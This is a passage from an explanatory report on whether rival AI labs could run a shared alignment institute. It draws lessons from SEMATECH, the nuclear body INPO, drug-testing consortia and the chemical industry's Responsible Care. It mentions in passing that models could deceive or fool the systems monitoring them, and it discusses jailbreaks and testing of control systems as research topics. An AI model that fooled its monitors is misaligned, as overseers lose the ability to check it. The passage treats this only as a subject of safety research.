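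Ho and colleagues suggest matching researchers' access to the work they do. Researchers can develop tests and search for weaknesses through an ordinary API. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal calculations, needs the weights and architecture, but often not those of the latest and most sensitive model. An institute could therefore study models that the labs no longer consider valuable secrets. It could also divide information among its teams and review papers for secrets before publication.

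These measures have drawbacks. A team that can't see another team's data can't easily check its work. Labs that help review papers could remove unfavorable findings along with trade secrets. An older model may also lack the problem that researchers most need to study. Still, a method that fails on last year's model will probably fail on this year's too, so an institute could at least use older models to rule out bad ideas.

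Computing power raises a similar difficulty, because the same chips can run a safety experiment or train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a computing cluster that several countries would own together, which would spread the cost and might increase trust in joint results. They suggest building it with tools that verify what people use it for, which would also test those tools. If labs instead donated time on their own computers, the institute would not have to pay for a cluster, but the labs could see what it was working on.

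### Can labs separate safety research from capability research?

Labs would find it much easier to share alignment methods if the methods didn't also make models more powerful. Hinton told the Shanghai conference that the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent of the techniques required to make AI smarter", according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). His hedges matter because the best-known alignment method also makes models more powerful.

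That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then trains the original model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers developed RLHF to train AI systems towards goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, such as being helpful without being rude.

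It also made chatbots commercially useful. Before this training, a language model mainly continues whatever text it receives. If a user asks how to reset a router, it might reply with three more questions about routers, because those often come next on a help forum. After the training, it usually answers the question, and people will pay for that.

Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance, and they point out that models are still vulnerable to jailbreaks despite such advances in alignment. So RLHF solved only part of the safety problem, though it was a great commercial success. It would also have been hard to classify under Ho and colleagues' publication rule, which makes safety findings public but lets members own or license commercially valuable inventions. RLHF is both, so members could have argued for years about whether outsiders should get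 it for free.

An institute could choose its projects by asking whether a lab would do the work anyway for commercial reasons. Labs had a strong commercial reason to develop RLHF once they saw that it improved their products. They have less reason to study whether a model could fool the system that monitors it, since few customers would notice the difference. An institute that concentrated on such questions would add more to what the labs already do and share fewer product improvements among rivals.

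Even this test would let through some research that makes models more powerful or easier to sell. A reliable monitoring system would let a company put AI agents into hospitals or banks that had thought them too risky. In the Stanford project that the Alignment Project funds, Silverstein and Ganguli want to make training more predictable, but they will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance.

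More systematically, Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety work for four risks of cooperating with a rival. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

| Area | Example | Main worries about sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's chips and security, or a rival could build in a secret way to cheat |
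| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A participant could steer the rules to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A rival could use it to develop harmful systems, or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Testing models jointly for dangerous abilities | Techniques for getting a model's best performance can also improve it, and some tests involve security secrets |

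They judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations can give developers useful knowledge, because testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

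The study is about countries such as the United States and China, so it applies only partly to rival companies. Two American labs would worry less about revealing their country's cyber defences to each other and more about trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues also didn't measure the benefits of cooperation, so an area harder to share could still be more worthwhile.

Even so, their ranking is awkward for supporters of a shared institute. The easiest things to share are mostly rules and ways of checking claims, which companies can develop through a body like the Forum or SAFA. An institute with its own computers would need the kind of infrastructure they found harder to share, and methods for training aligned models are not among their four areas. They identify one promising exception, which is cooperation on testing the systems that monitor and control AI. This doesn't seem to carry the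 same risks as testing the models directly. Labs could share these tests without revealing how they train their models, so this might be a good first project for an institute.

### The effect on safety teams at the labs

An institute would also need researchers, and many of the best candidates already work at the labs. Ho and colleagues raise the objection that hiring them away could make the labs' own models less safe. Safety researchers may do better work when they can see how colleagues are building a system and ask them about it. A lab also needs people who can recognise a problem in time to fix it. If ten researchers left to study deception at an institute, their lab might release its next model with nobody who knew how to test it for deception.

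To limit the loss of researchers from labs, Ho and colleagues suggest offering them dual appointments or advisory roles at the institute. Someone might spend three days a week at a lab and two at the institute, and carry knowledge between the two. They add that the loss may matter less if safety practice becomes a routine part of running a lab, separate from research. A lab could then apply the institute's methods without employing the people who invented them, much as a hospital uses drugs that its doctors didn't discover.

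Dual appointments solve the staffing problem but make the secrecy problem worse, since the same person would regularly move between a lab and its rivals' researchers. The lab would also still pay most of their salary, and might not welcome a paper showing that its latest model was unsafe. An institute could reduce both the secrecy problem and this conflict of interest by hiring more of its permanent staff from universities and using people from the labs mainly as advisers.

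In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio rejects the view that safety researchers do more good by staying. He admits that the labs offer far more information and resources, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in the matter, since he is recruiting for LawZero, an alignment laboratory independent of the frontier labs. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, over five times the Alignment Project's total. It is not a shared institute, because the frontier labs don't jointly fund or govern it.

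Researchers are already leaving the big companies. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent AI labs founded over two years that had raised a combined $23 billion. Some of them, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, say safety is central to their work. A shared institute might therefore attract people who would have left their labs anyway, which weakens the talent-drain objection. But it would have to compete with start-ups that can offer equity, which a non-profit institute could not.

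## What did SEMATECH achieve, and does the comparison hold?

AI labs have so far shared information, grants and one round of testing. In the late 1980s American chip makers went much further through SEMATECH, a consortium that ran a research plant with money from its members and the federal government. Economists still disagree about how much SEMATECH achieved.

American companies held more than half of the world semiconductor market in 1982. By the time they founded SEMATECH, their share had slipped to about 38%, while Japan's had risen from 28% to 44%, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech Expands its Role in Contamination Control*. Many Americans credited Japan's success partly to joint research projects that its chip makers had run in the late 1970s. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the American decline might threaten national security.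 SEMATECH opened that August. It had 13 members at first and 14 by 1988, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*. The members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, together owned about 80% of the country's chip-making capacity.

### How the consortium worked

SEMATECH's by-laws prohibited it from selling chips. Members still competed over products and could spend whatever they liked on their own research. They shared a plant in Austin, Texas, and its staff. In 1991 SEMATECH had 716 staff, of whom 219 were on loan from member companies, usually for two years. Those on loan made up nearly 60% of the technical staff, according to the General Accounting Office's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). The office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal programmes for Congress.

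SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. The Defense Department contributed up to half through its research agency, DARPA, and the members had to match its money. By the end of 1991 the members had paid $393 million and DARPA $370 million. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in sales paid 2%, while one with $5 billion paid 0.3%. Each member had one vote on the board, whatever it paid.

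SEMATECH's rules discouraged companies from staying out and waiting for the results. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could sell it only to members for the first year. Members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's inventions for two years. A company that joined late had to pay the dues it had missed, and a member that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice.

The federal money also made free riding less of a problem. In the earlier example of a study that costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of four labs, at least three labs have to split the cost for each of them to gain. If the government covers half the cost, two labs can split the remaining 5 and each gain 1.5.

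These rules lost SEMATECH goodwill outside its membership. T.J. Rodgers, chief executive of the smaller chip maker Cypress, called it an "exclusive country club", according to MIT Technology Review (2011). GAO asked executives at ten chip makers that had not joined, and most said they couldn't afford the minimum dues. The ten companies had generally received slight benefits at most, though five of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. In 1991 SEMATECH gave up the year of exclusive sales, because American equipment makers needed customers around the world to survive. Members kept only the right to order new machines first. Rockwell, a member, pointed out the paradox that SEMATECH could help American suppliers only by letting them sell the same improved machines to Japanese chip makers.

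### Why it turned to the equipment suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, building a factory and using it to develop better ways of making chips. DARPA doubted the plan was adequate. Before providing money in May 1988, it got SEMATECH to promise a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of its budget on outside research, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

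A year later, an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and most of the rest from Japan. SEMATECH concluded that its suppliers might not survive. It cut its work on manufacturing methods, dropped research on testing and packaging chips, and began paying suppliers to improve their machines. By 1991, about 48% of the budget supported research outside SEMATECH, and the plant was using only about 60% of its capacity. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes the original aims as hard to achieve and the new ones as focused on generic technology and the equipment industry.

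GAO recorded the suppliers' loss of sales as the reason for SEMATECH's focus on suppliers, rather than rivals' unwillingness to share process secrets, the exact combinations of temperature, gas and timing that make one company's factory better than another's. Working through suppliers did let members keep many of these secrets, since they bought similar machines and could ask for improvements without explaining everything they did with them. But members also seem to have been fairly open with one another. GAO reported that in many cases they discovered they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

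The change of plan was expensive. SEMATECH had already ordered specialised machines for making memory chips and could not cancel all the orders. It bought one memory tester for $500,000 in 1989 and sold it for $105,000 two years later. SEMATECH also lost members over the change. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned better chip-making processes in favour of cash grants to equipment companies.

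### What the members got for their money

SEMATECH expected to be able to make chips with features 0.35 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, using only American equipment, by the end of 1992. GAO found it was on schedule. But SEMATECH's stated mission had been to regain world leadership in manufacturing, and SEMATECH and several members told GAO that success would only bring American equipment level with Japan's.

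American chip makers also raised their yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work, from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991. Japan's yield rose from 75% to 93% over the same period, so the gap narrowed from 15 percentage points to 9. VLSI Research, a market research firm, credited SEMATECH with this improvement, but no one can tell from its figures how American companies would have done without the consortium.

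SEMATECH may have been most useful for things that no single company could impose on its suppliers. The supplier Silicon Valley Group was trying to develop 28 subsystems for one machine at once because several chip makers had each asked for changes. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, which cut development time by nine months, and the first ten subsystems became the standard model. SEMATECH also wrote a formula for the full cost of owning a machine, including its price, its running costs and the chips it ruined. At least eight members adopted the formula.

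In 1992 GAO asked the 14 original members whether the consortium had been worth the money. Every member but Micron replied.

| Overall return, by the member's own account | Members |
|---|---|
| Broke even or better | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
| Broke even or better for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Less than expected | Harris, LSI Logic |
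| No overall answer | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |

These answers probably overstate SEMATECH's benefits somewhat, because Congress was then deciding whether to renew its funding and the members wanted it to. Intel gave GAO no overall figure, but Irwin and Klenow cite a press report that Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million in return for contributing about $17 million a year.

Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits From Collaboration*, calculated SEMATECH members' internal rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. This is the yearly interest rate that would make an investment's benefits just equal its costs. According to Flamm and Wang, the study did not estimate the benefit to society or the effect on members' other research spending. Limiting the sample to completed projects may also have left out some of the failures. Such studies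 are rare, partly because consortium managers and members expect them to lack rigour, according to Link and Finan (1997) in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*. After SEMATECH had operated for nearly 20 years, one of its strategists claimed that members earned 540% a year on their investment, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*.

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Texas, John Horrigan instead measured how the stock market value of members and other companies changed when SEMATECH announced a technical advance. The announcements helped companies that both made chips and built computers or other systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They did little for companies that mainly made chips, such as Intel. Some companies outside the consortium also seemed to gain a little, which suggests that its benefits spilled over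 to them.

The members' response when federal money ended in 1996 is better evidence of how much they valued SEMATECH than what they told GAO. In 1992 ten of the 12 remaining members had indicated that they would not pay more if the government cut its annual contribution from $100 million to $80 million. When the government later withdrew altogether, the companies paid more than they had before. According to Flamm and Wang, the one certain finding about SEMATECH is that a substantial portion of its members must have thought it worth the price. The members reorganised it as International SEMATECH in 1999, with five foreign companies among its 13 members.

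### Whether members did more research

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of why companies joined SEMATECH. Companies might have joined to commit one another to research that they would otherwise have neglected because rivals would benefit from it, which would raise members' total research spending. Or they might have joined to stop paying separately for the same work, which would lower that spending.

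The study compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American firms, including six SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. It controlled for each firm's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year. SEMATECH members' research spending was about 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales lower than the other firms' behaviour would predict. If 1.4 points is typical, members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, or about 9% of the whole industry's total.

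The saving seems too large for a consortium with a $200 million budget, but Irwin and Klenow's model shows how it could happen. Suppose that 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales and the government matches them. The pool then equals 28% of one member's sales. Let θ be the value to a member of each pooled dollar, compared with a dollar of its own research. If the member wants the same amount of useful research as before, it can cut its own spending by 28θ% of sales, and its total spending, including its dues, changes by

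1 − 28θ (in percentage points of sales).

A fall of 1.4 points requires θ to be only about 0.09, which means a pooled dollar would be worth about nine cents of a company's own research. Such a small value is enough because each member had the use of $28 of research for every dollar it paid in. This is a rough illustration, since real members differed in size and paid different shares of their sales.

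Flamm and Wang found serious problems in the study. Irwin and Klenow had switched the labels on two sets of results, and one estimate reported as a fall of 1.04 points was really close to zero. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Flamm and Wang corrected the data, added 46 firms and extended the period to 1998, but the estimates remained imprecise and changed depending on which firms they included. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

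They also disputed what a reduction would mean. If 14 companies stop repeating the same experiment, they spend less and learn just as much. Sharing can even lead to more research. Suppose a new product costs 30 in preliminary work and 20 in final development, and would earn 45. A company working alone would lose 5, so it would drop the idea. If two companies split the preliminary work, each spends 35 to earn 45, so both go ahead.

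The same saving is more worrying among AI labs, because a lab that gets safety research more cheaply might spend the money it saves on a more capable model rather than on more safety work. Irwin and Klenow's finding, if it is right, is evidence that consortium members do cut their own spending. Having teams at two labs test the same method may also be less wasteful than it looks, because the teams might disagree.

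### Why the industry recovered

American chip makers stopped losing ground soon after SEMATECH opened. Their share of the world market rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991, according to figures that GAO cites from the research firm Dataquest. GAO thought it unclear how much SEMATECH had contributed. AT&T, a SEMATECH member, warned that American companies usually held their share in recessions and lost it in recoveries.

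Irwin and Klenow thought three other changes at about the same time might explain most of the recovery. The dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad. The United States and Japan signed a trade agreement that shielded American companies from some of the competition. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* lists major trade measures alongside SEMATECH as parts of one government effort. Customers also bought relatively more microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, and relatively fewer memory chips.

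The timing also counts against giving SEMATECH most of the credit. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH was still getting started and had not yet decided to focus on suppliers. New machines take years to develop and install, so they could hardly have raised profits that soon. Members did become more profitable than other chip makers after 1988, by 5 to 7 percentage points in return on sales and roughly 2 to 5 in return on assets. But the members included some of the country's largest chip makers, which may have gained more than others from the trade agreement or the growing demand for microprocessors.

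On the evidence, SEMATECH probably helped American equipment makers survive and was worth the money to most of its members, but nobody has shown that it rescued the industry. Some critics gave it no credit at all. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called its record "a warning rather than a blueprint" while Congress was considering whether to renew its funding.

### How AI safety bodies compare

The table sets SEMATECH, in about 1991, beside the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority, SAFA.

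| | SEMATECH | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Better American chip manufacturing | Safer frontier models, through best practices, research and information sharing | Common safety standards for the most advanced models |
| Budget | About $200 million a year | $3 million in operating revenue in 2025, plus a separate $12 million research fund | Not announced |
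| Staff | 716, including 219 on loan from members | Small, judging by its budget | Leaders still under discussion |
| Government's role | Paid up to half and reviewed progress, but did not run the research | No share in governing it | No oversight planned |
| What members shared | A plant, engineers, test data, equipment specifications and the cost of improving suppliers' machines | Warnings, jailbreaks, guidance and grants for outside researchers | Standards, incident-reporting rules and a list of qualified auditors |
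| What members gained | Cheaper, more reliable machines and the right to order them first | Early warnings, common methods and public trust | Predictable rules, public trust and influence over the standards |
| Exits | Three members left in 1992–93 after the change of strategy | None known | Terms undecided |

SEMATECH had more than 60 times the Forum's 2025 revenue, even before allowing for inflation. Frontier labs could afford to give the Forum much more. If its six members each paid SEMATECH's maximum annual contribution of $15 million, the Forum would have $90 million a year. But the Forum has not so far tried to build anything as expensive as a chip plant, and a bigger budget alone would not give it access to its members' unreleased models.

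SEMATECH also gave outsiders far more to examine than the Forum does. Because taxpayers paid nearly half its costs, Congress had its auditors review the consortium every year. They reported members' views of their returns, how much of the plant was idle and how much SEMATECH lost on a second-hand memory tester. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) noted that the 1990 accounts had omitted payments to a former chief operating officer. By contrast, the public does not know how many warnings the Forum's members have exchanged. Government matching funds might therefore be worth having for the audits alone, though labs might accept a smaller budget to avoid them.

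Public money gave the government some influence too. The government could not rewrite SEMATECH's research programme, because Congress had limited the Defense Department's power to do so, but it could attach conditions to its funding. DARPA asked for a better plan before it paid. GAO's 1990 report *Federal Research* suggested making further funds depend on whether members worked closely with their suppliers. SAFA has no comparable funder outside the industry.

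SEMATECH's turn towards suppliers may be the strongest parallel. AI labs also share outside suppliers, such as the groups that build dangerous-capability tests or evaluate models before release. If six labs each want tests in a different format, they waste those groups' time, as the chip makers did with Silicon Valley Group. The AI Safety Fund already pays for some shared tests, including the one for virology. A joint body could go further and agree on one format for giving evaluators access, without asking any lab how it trains its models.

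A shared alignment institute would have to do something closer to SEMATECH's first plan, which the consortium largely gave up. SEMATECH mainly funded projects of one to three years that helped suppliers, so it is a poor example of rivals doing long-term research together, according to the abstract of a research grant on consortium governance published by Grantome. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American consortium founded in 1982, was meant for longer-term work, but its members' wish for quicker commercial returns conflicted with that aim, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). Alignment research may also take years to pay off, and its progress is harder to measure. Engineers can measure the width of a line on a chip, and SEMATECH could tell when a project had fallen behind, but nobody has an equally good measure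 of whether a model will behave as intended when no one is checking.

### The case for a "SEMATECH for AI"

The Fulcrum, an American opinion site, has published a proposal for a "SEMATECH for AI" that would reduce duplicated work at labs, universities and non-profits. The consortium would have a narrow remit and depend on private money. It would pay for pre-competitive research that the market neglects, share the results widely and then close. The government would help companies to coordinate and then withdraw, without choosing winners or managing the research.

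SEMATECH's history fits only part of the proposal. The government did leave the research programme to the companies, and GAO thought that was right because they best understood their own weaknesses. But the government also paid nearly half the bill for eight years and pressed for better planning. SEMATECH did not share its early results widely, because it gave members a head start to make their dues worthwhile. It also stayed open after federal funding stopped. GAO complained in 1992 that nobody had set criteria for when that funding should end, which supports setting a limit from the start, but SEMATECH is not an example of such a limit.

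SEMATECH's head start for members is an especially bad model for safety research, because a lab without the latest method might cause an accident that harms everyone. A safety consortium would therefore lack one of the main rewards SEMATECH could offer for joining.

SEMATECH existed mainly to make its members more competitive. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) quotes a speaker who traced SEMATECH's origin to an outside threat, the growing strength of Japan's chip makers. Members could help one another because each expected to do better against that threat. One machine that SEMATECH helped improve saved over $2 million a year when a factory ran it at full capacity, so chip makers wanted such improvements without outside pressure.

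AI labs are mainly racing one another, and the fear that others will cut corners "pushes all to speed up", as a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Lawfare put it. A safety consortium's most valuable finding might be that a member's next model is too dangerous to release. If that model would earn $1 billion a month, a one-month delay would cost the lab more than 60 times SEMATECH's largest annual fee. SEMATECH never had to ask a member to give up anything close to that much, so its members' willingness to keep paying is little evidence that labs would agree to delay a release.

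Some safety work does resemble SEMATECH's. Customers want models that resist jailbreaks and follow instructions, so labs could pool research on those problems and all have better products to sell. The closest match so far is the labs' reported cooperation against companies that copy their models. Like SEMATECH, it targets an outside rival and does not require any participant to give up a product, which may be why the labs agreed to it more readily than to testing one another's unreleased models.

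## Have joint safety bodies in other industries reduced harm?

SEMATECH aimed to help its members make better chips, so its record is weak evidence on whether rivals can make an industry safer together. Better evidence comes from nuclear power, drug testing, chemicals and cars. The nuclear and drug bodies seem to have worked. The chemical industry's programme did little to reduce pollution, though it may have prevented accidents. Governments on two continents accused car makers of using technical cooperation to hold back pollution controls.

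### Nuclear power and INPO

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal ones, and that December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman later said that each company licensed to run a reactor was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at one plant would hurt them all (Rees 1994, quoted in Barnett and King 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*). Rees wrote *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, and considered the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

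The American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO's inspections worked when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for one inspection and could not come from the utility that owned the plant. The team spent about two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They also watched the plant's operators do simulator exercises.

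INPO gave the results of its plant evaluations only to site managers and utility chief executives. It shared useful lessons with the whole industry without naming the plant. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. An executive at NRG Energy who had long watched INPO told Claims Journal (2010) that the chief executives really challenge one another at these meetings. They have good reason to, since a bad accident at one plant could turn the public against all the others.

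The grades also affected what owners paid for insurance. Owners of nuclear plants insure their own sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not copy them, and it charged the best plants less. No owner had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

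A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also inspects the plants and can close them. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO kept sending inspectors and letters. It could not close the plant itself, but its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel convened by INPO condemned it. INPO's criticism helped force out several top executives in 1988.

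All this took far more money than any AI safety body has had. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 operating revenue. INPO had about 400 employees and matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators they inspected.

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO opened. By 2011 they had far fewer emergency shutdowns a year, and the oil-spill commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen sixfold since the 1980s. It is harder to show that INPO was the cause. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC regulated more strictly after Three Mile Island, and state regulators more often refused to let utilities recover their operating costs. Operators also lengthened the planned time between refuellings from 12 months to 18, which would have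 changed how often plants stopped even without INPO's inspections. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits INPO, but also the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and the NRC's focus on the largest risks.

Studies of plant performance have not settled whether INPO reduced harm. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as showing that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. This research appears to be a master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer model of how information passes between INPO and the industry and connected it to an existing model of a utility. Such a model can show how shared lessons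 might improve a plant, but the size of the benefit depends on the modeller's assumptions, so it is much weaker evidence than a comparison of real plants would be.

The absence of another meltdown doesn't prove much either. American plants have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If serious accidents happened on average once every 2,250 reactor-years, we would expect two in that time, but the chance of having none would still be e⁻², or about 14%. There was also at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The hole had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

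INPO probably made plants safer, but most of the evidence comes from episodes such as Peach Bottom, where one can trace what INPO did and what happened next. INPO's grades would be better evidence, but it keeps them secret.

New reactor companies may weaken the arrangement by not joining. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, thought it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Many of these companies have not yet built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that established owners have. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

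Meanwhile the NRC plans to inspect plants less. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, recommended streamlining several NRC offices, including the one that conducts investigations. Less oversight may be reasonable for companies that INPO inspects thoroughly. But if INPO's success persuades the government to reduce its oversight, INPO will lose some of the power that made companies listen to it, just as companies outside INPO begin to build reactors.

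### Drug companies' shared tests for toxicity

Drug companies have to test a new drug on animals before giving it to people, but the standard blood tests for kidney damage often give a clear warning only after the kidneys have lost much of their function. By the early 2000s, several companies had found urine proteins whose levels rose sooner. But regulators had little reason to trust a test that only one company had checked, and a company that used such a test risked getting an alarming result that nobody knew how to interpret.

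The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit organisation in Arizona, formed the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium in 2006 to deal with this problem, with advice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug companies shared tests they had developed privately and checked one another's. Researchers gave rats various substances, some of which damage the kidneys, then measured proteins in the rats' urine. Pathologists examined the kidneys under a microscope. A protein was useful if its level rose when the pathologists found damage and stayed low when they didn't.

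In 2008 the FDA and its European counterpart accepted seven urinary proteins as evidence of kidney damage in rat studies, to supplement the existing tests. Merck and Novartis had supplied much of the data. Japan's regulator followed in 2010. Acceptance for human trials took longer, because a protein that indicates kidney damage in rats may not do so in people. In 2018 the FDA accepted a panel of six urine markers for use alongside the standard measures in early trials with healthy volunteers. The consortium had worked on that panel with a second consortium, managed by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health.

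These decisions show that rivals can produce a safety method that a regulator trusts, but not how many patients avoided kidney damage as a result. That number would be hard to measure because a drug that fails in rats never reaches patients.

The companies had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They compete to sell drugs, not kidney tests, and each saves money by dropping a toxic drug early. Regulators also offered official acceptance of the tests, which no company could easily have got alone. AI labs also have shared tests, such as the virology test that the AI Safety Fund paid for, but no American agency decides whether a lab's tests are good enough before it releases a model. A lab therefore gains less from helping to improve them.

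### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry started Responsible Care the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade association, adopted it in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s.

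The association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had six codes containing over 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention, emergency planning and worker safety. The codes specified what companies had to manage but not how much they had to achieve. King and Lenox (2000) note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the waste-reduction rule by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes.

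King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each chemical by how small a spill its owner must report. A chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counted 5,000 times as much per pound as one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

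Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look worse.

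After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Without this comparison, the programme would have looked like a success, because the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. AI labs could similarly overrate a joint body if they credited it with every improvement its members made after joining.

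*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) later found that membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced accidents. It studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect accidents. The study therefore estimated the effect of membership using differences in pressure from pollution regulators, which makes a company more likely to join but should not directly affect accidents at its plants. This method gave a fall of about three accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%. A simpler comparison of members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate may be too high, since a company under pressure over pollution might also run its plants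 more carefully. Even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

The same two economists found the opposite for pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. All plants were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress.

A company might do better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks its own plant and stops production, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The programme may have spread advice that members were glad to follow when it saved them money, but it had much less effect where the advice mainly helped other people.

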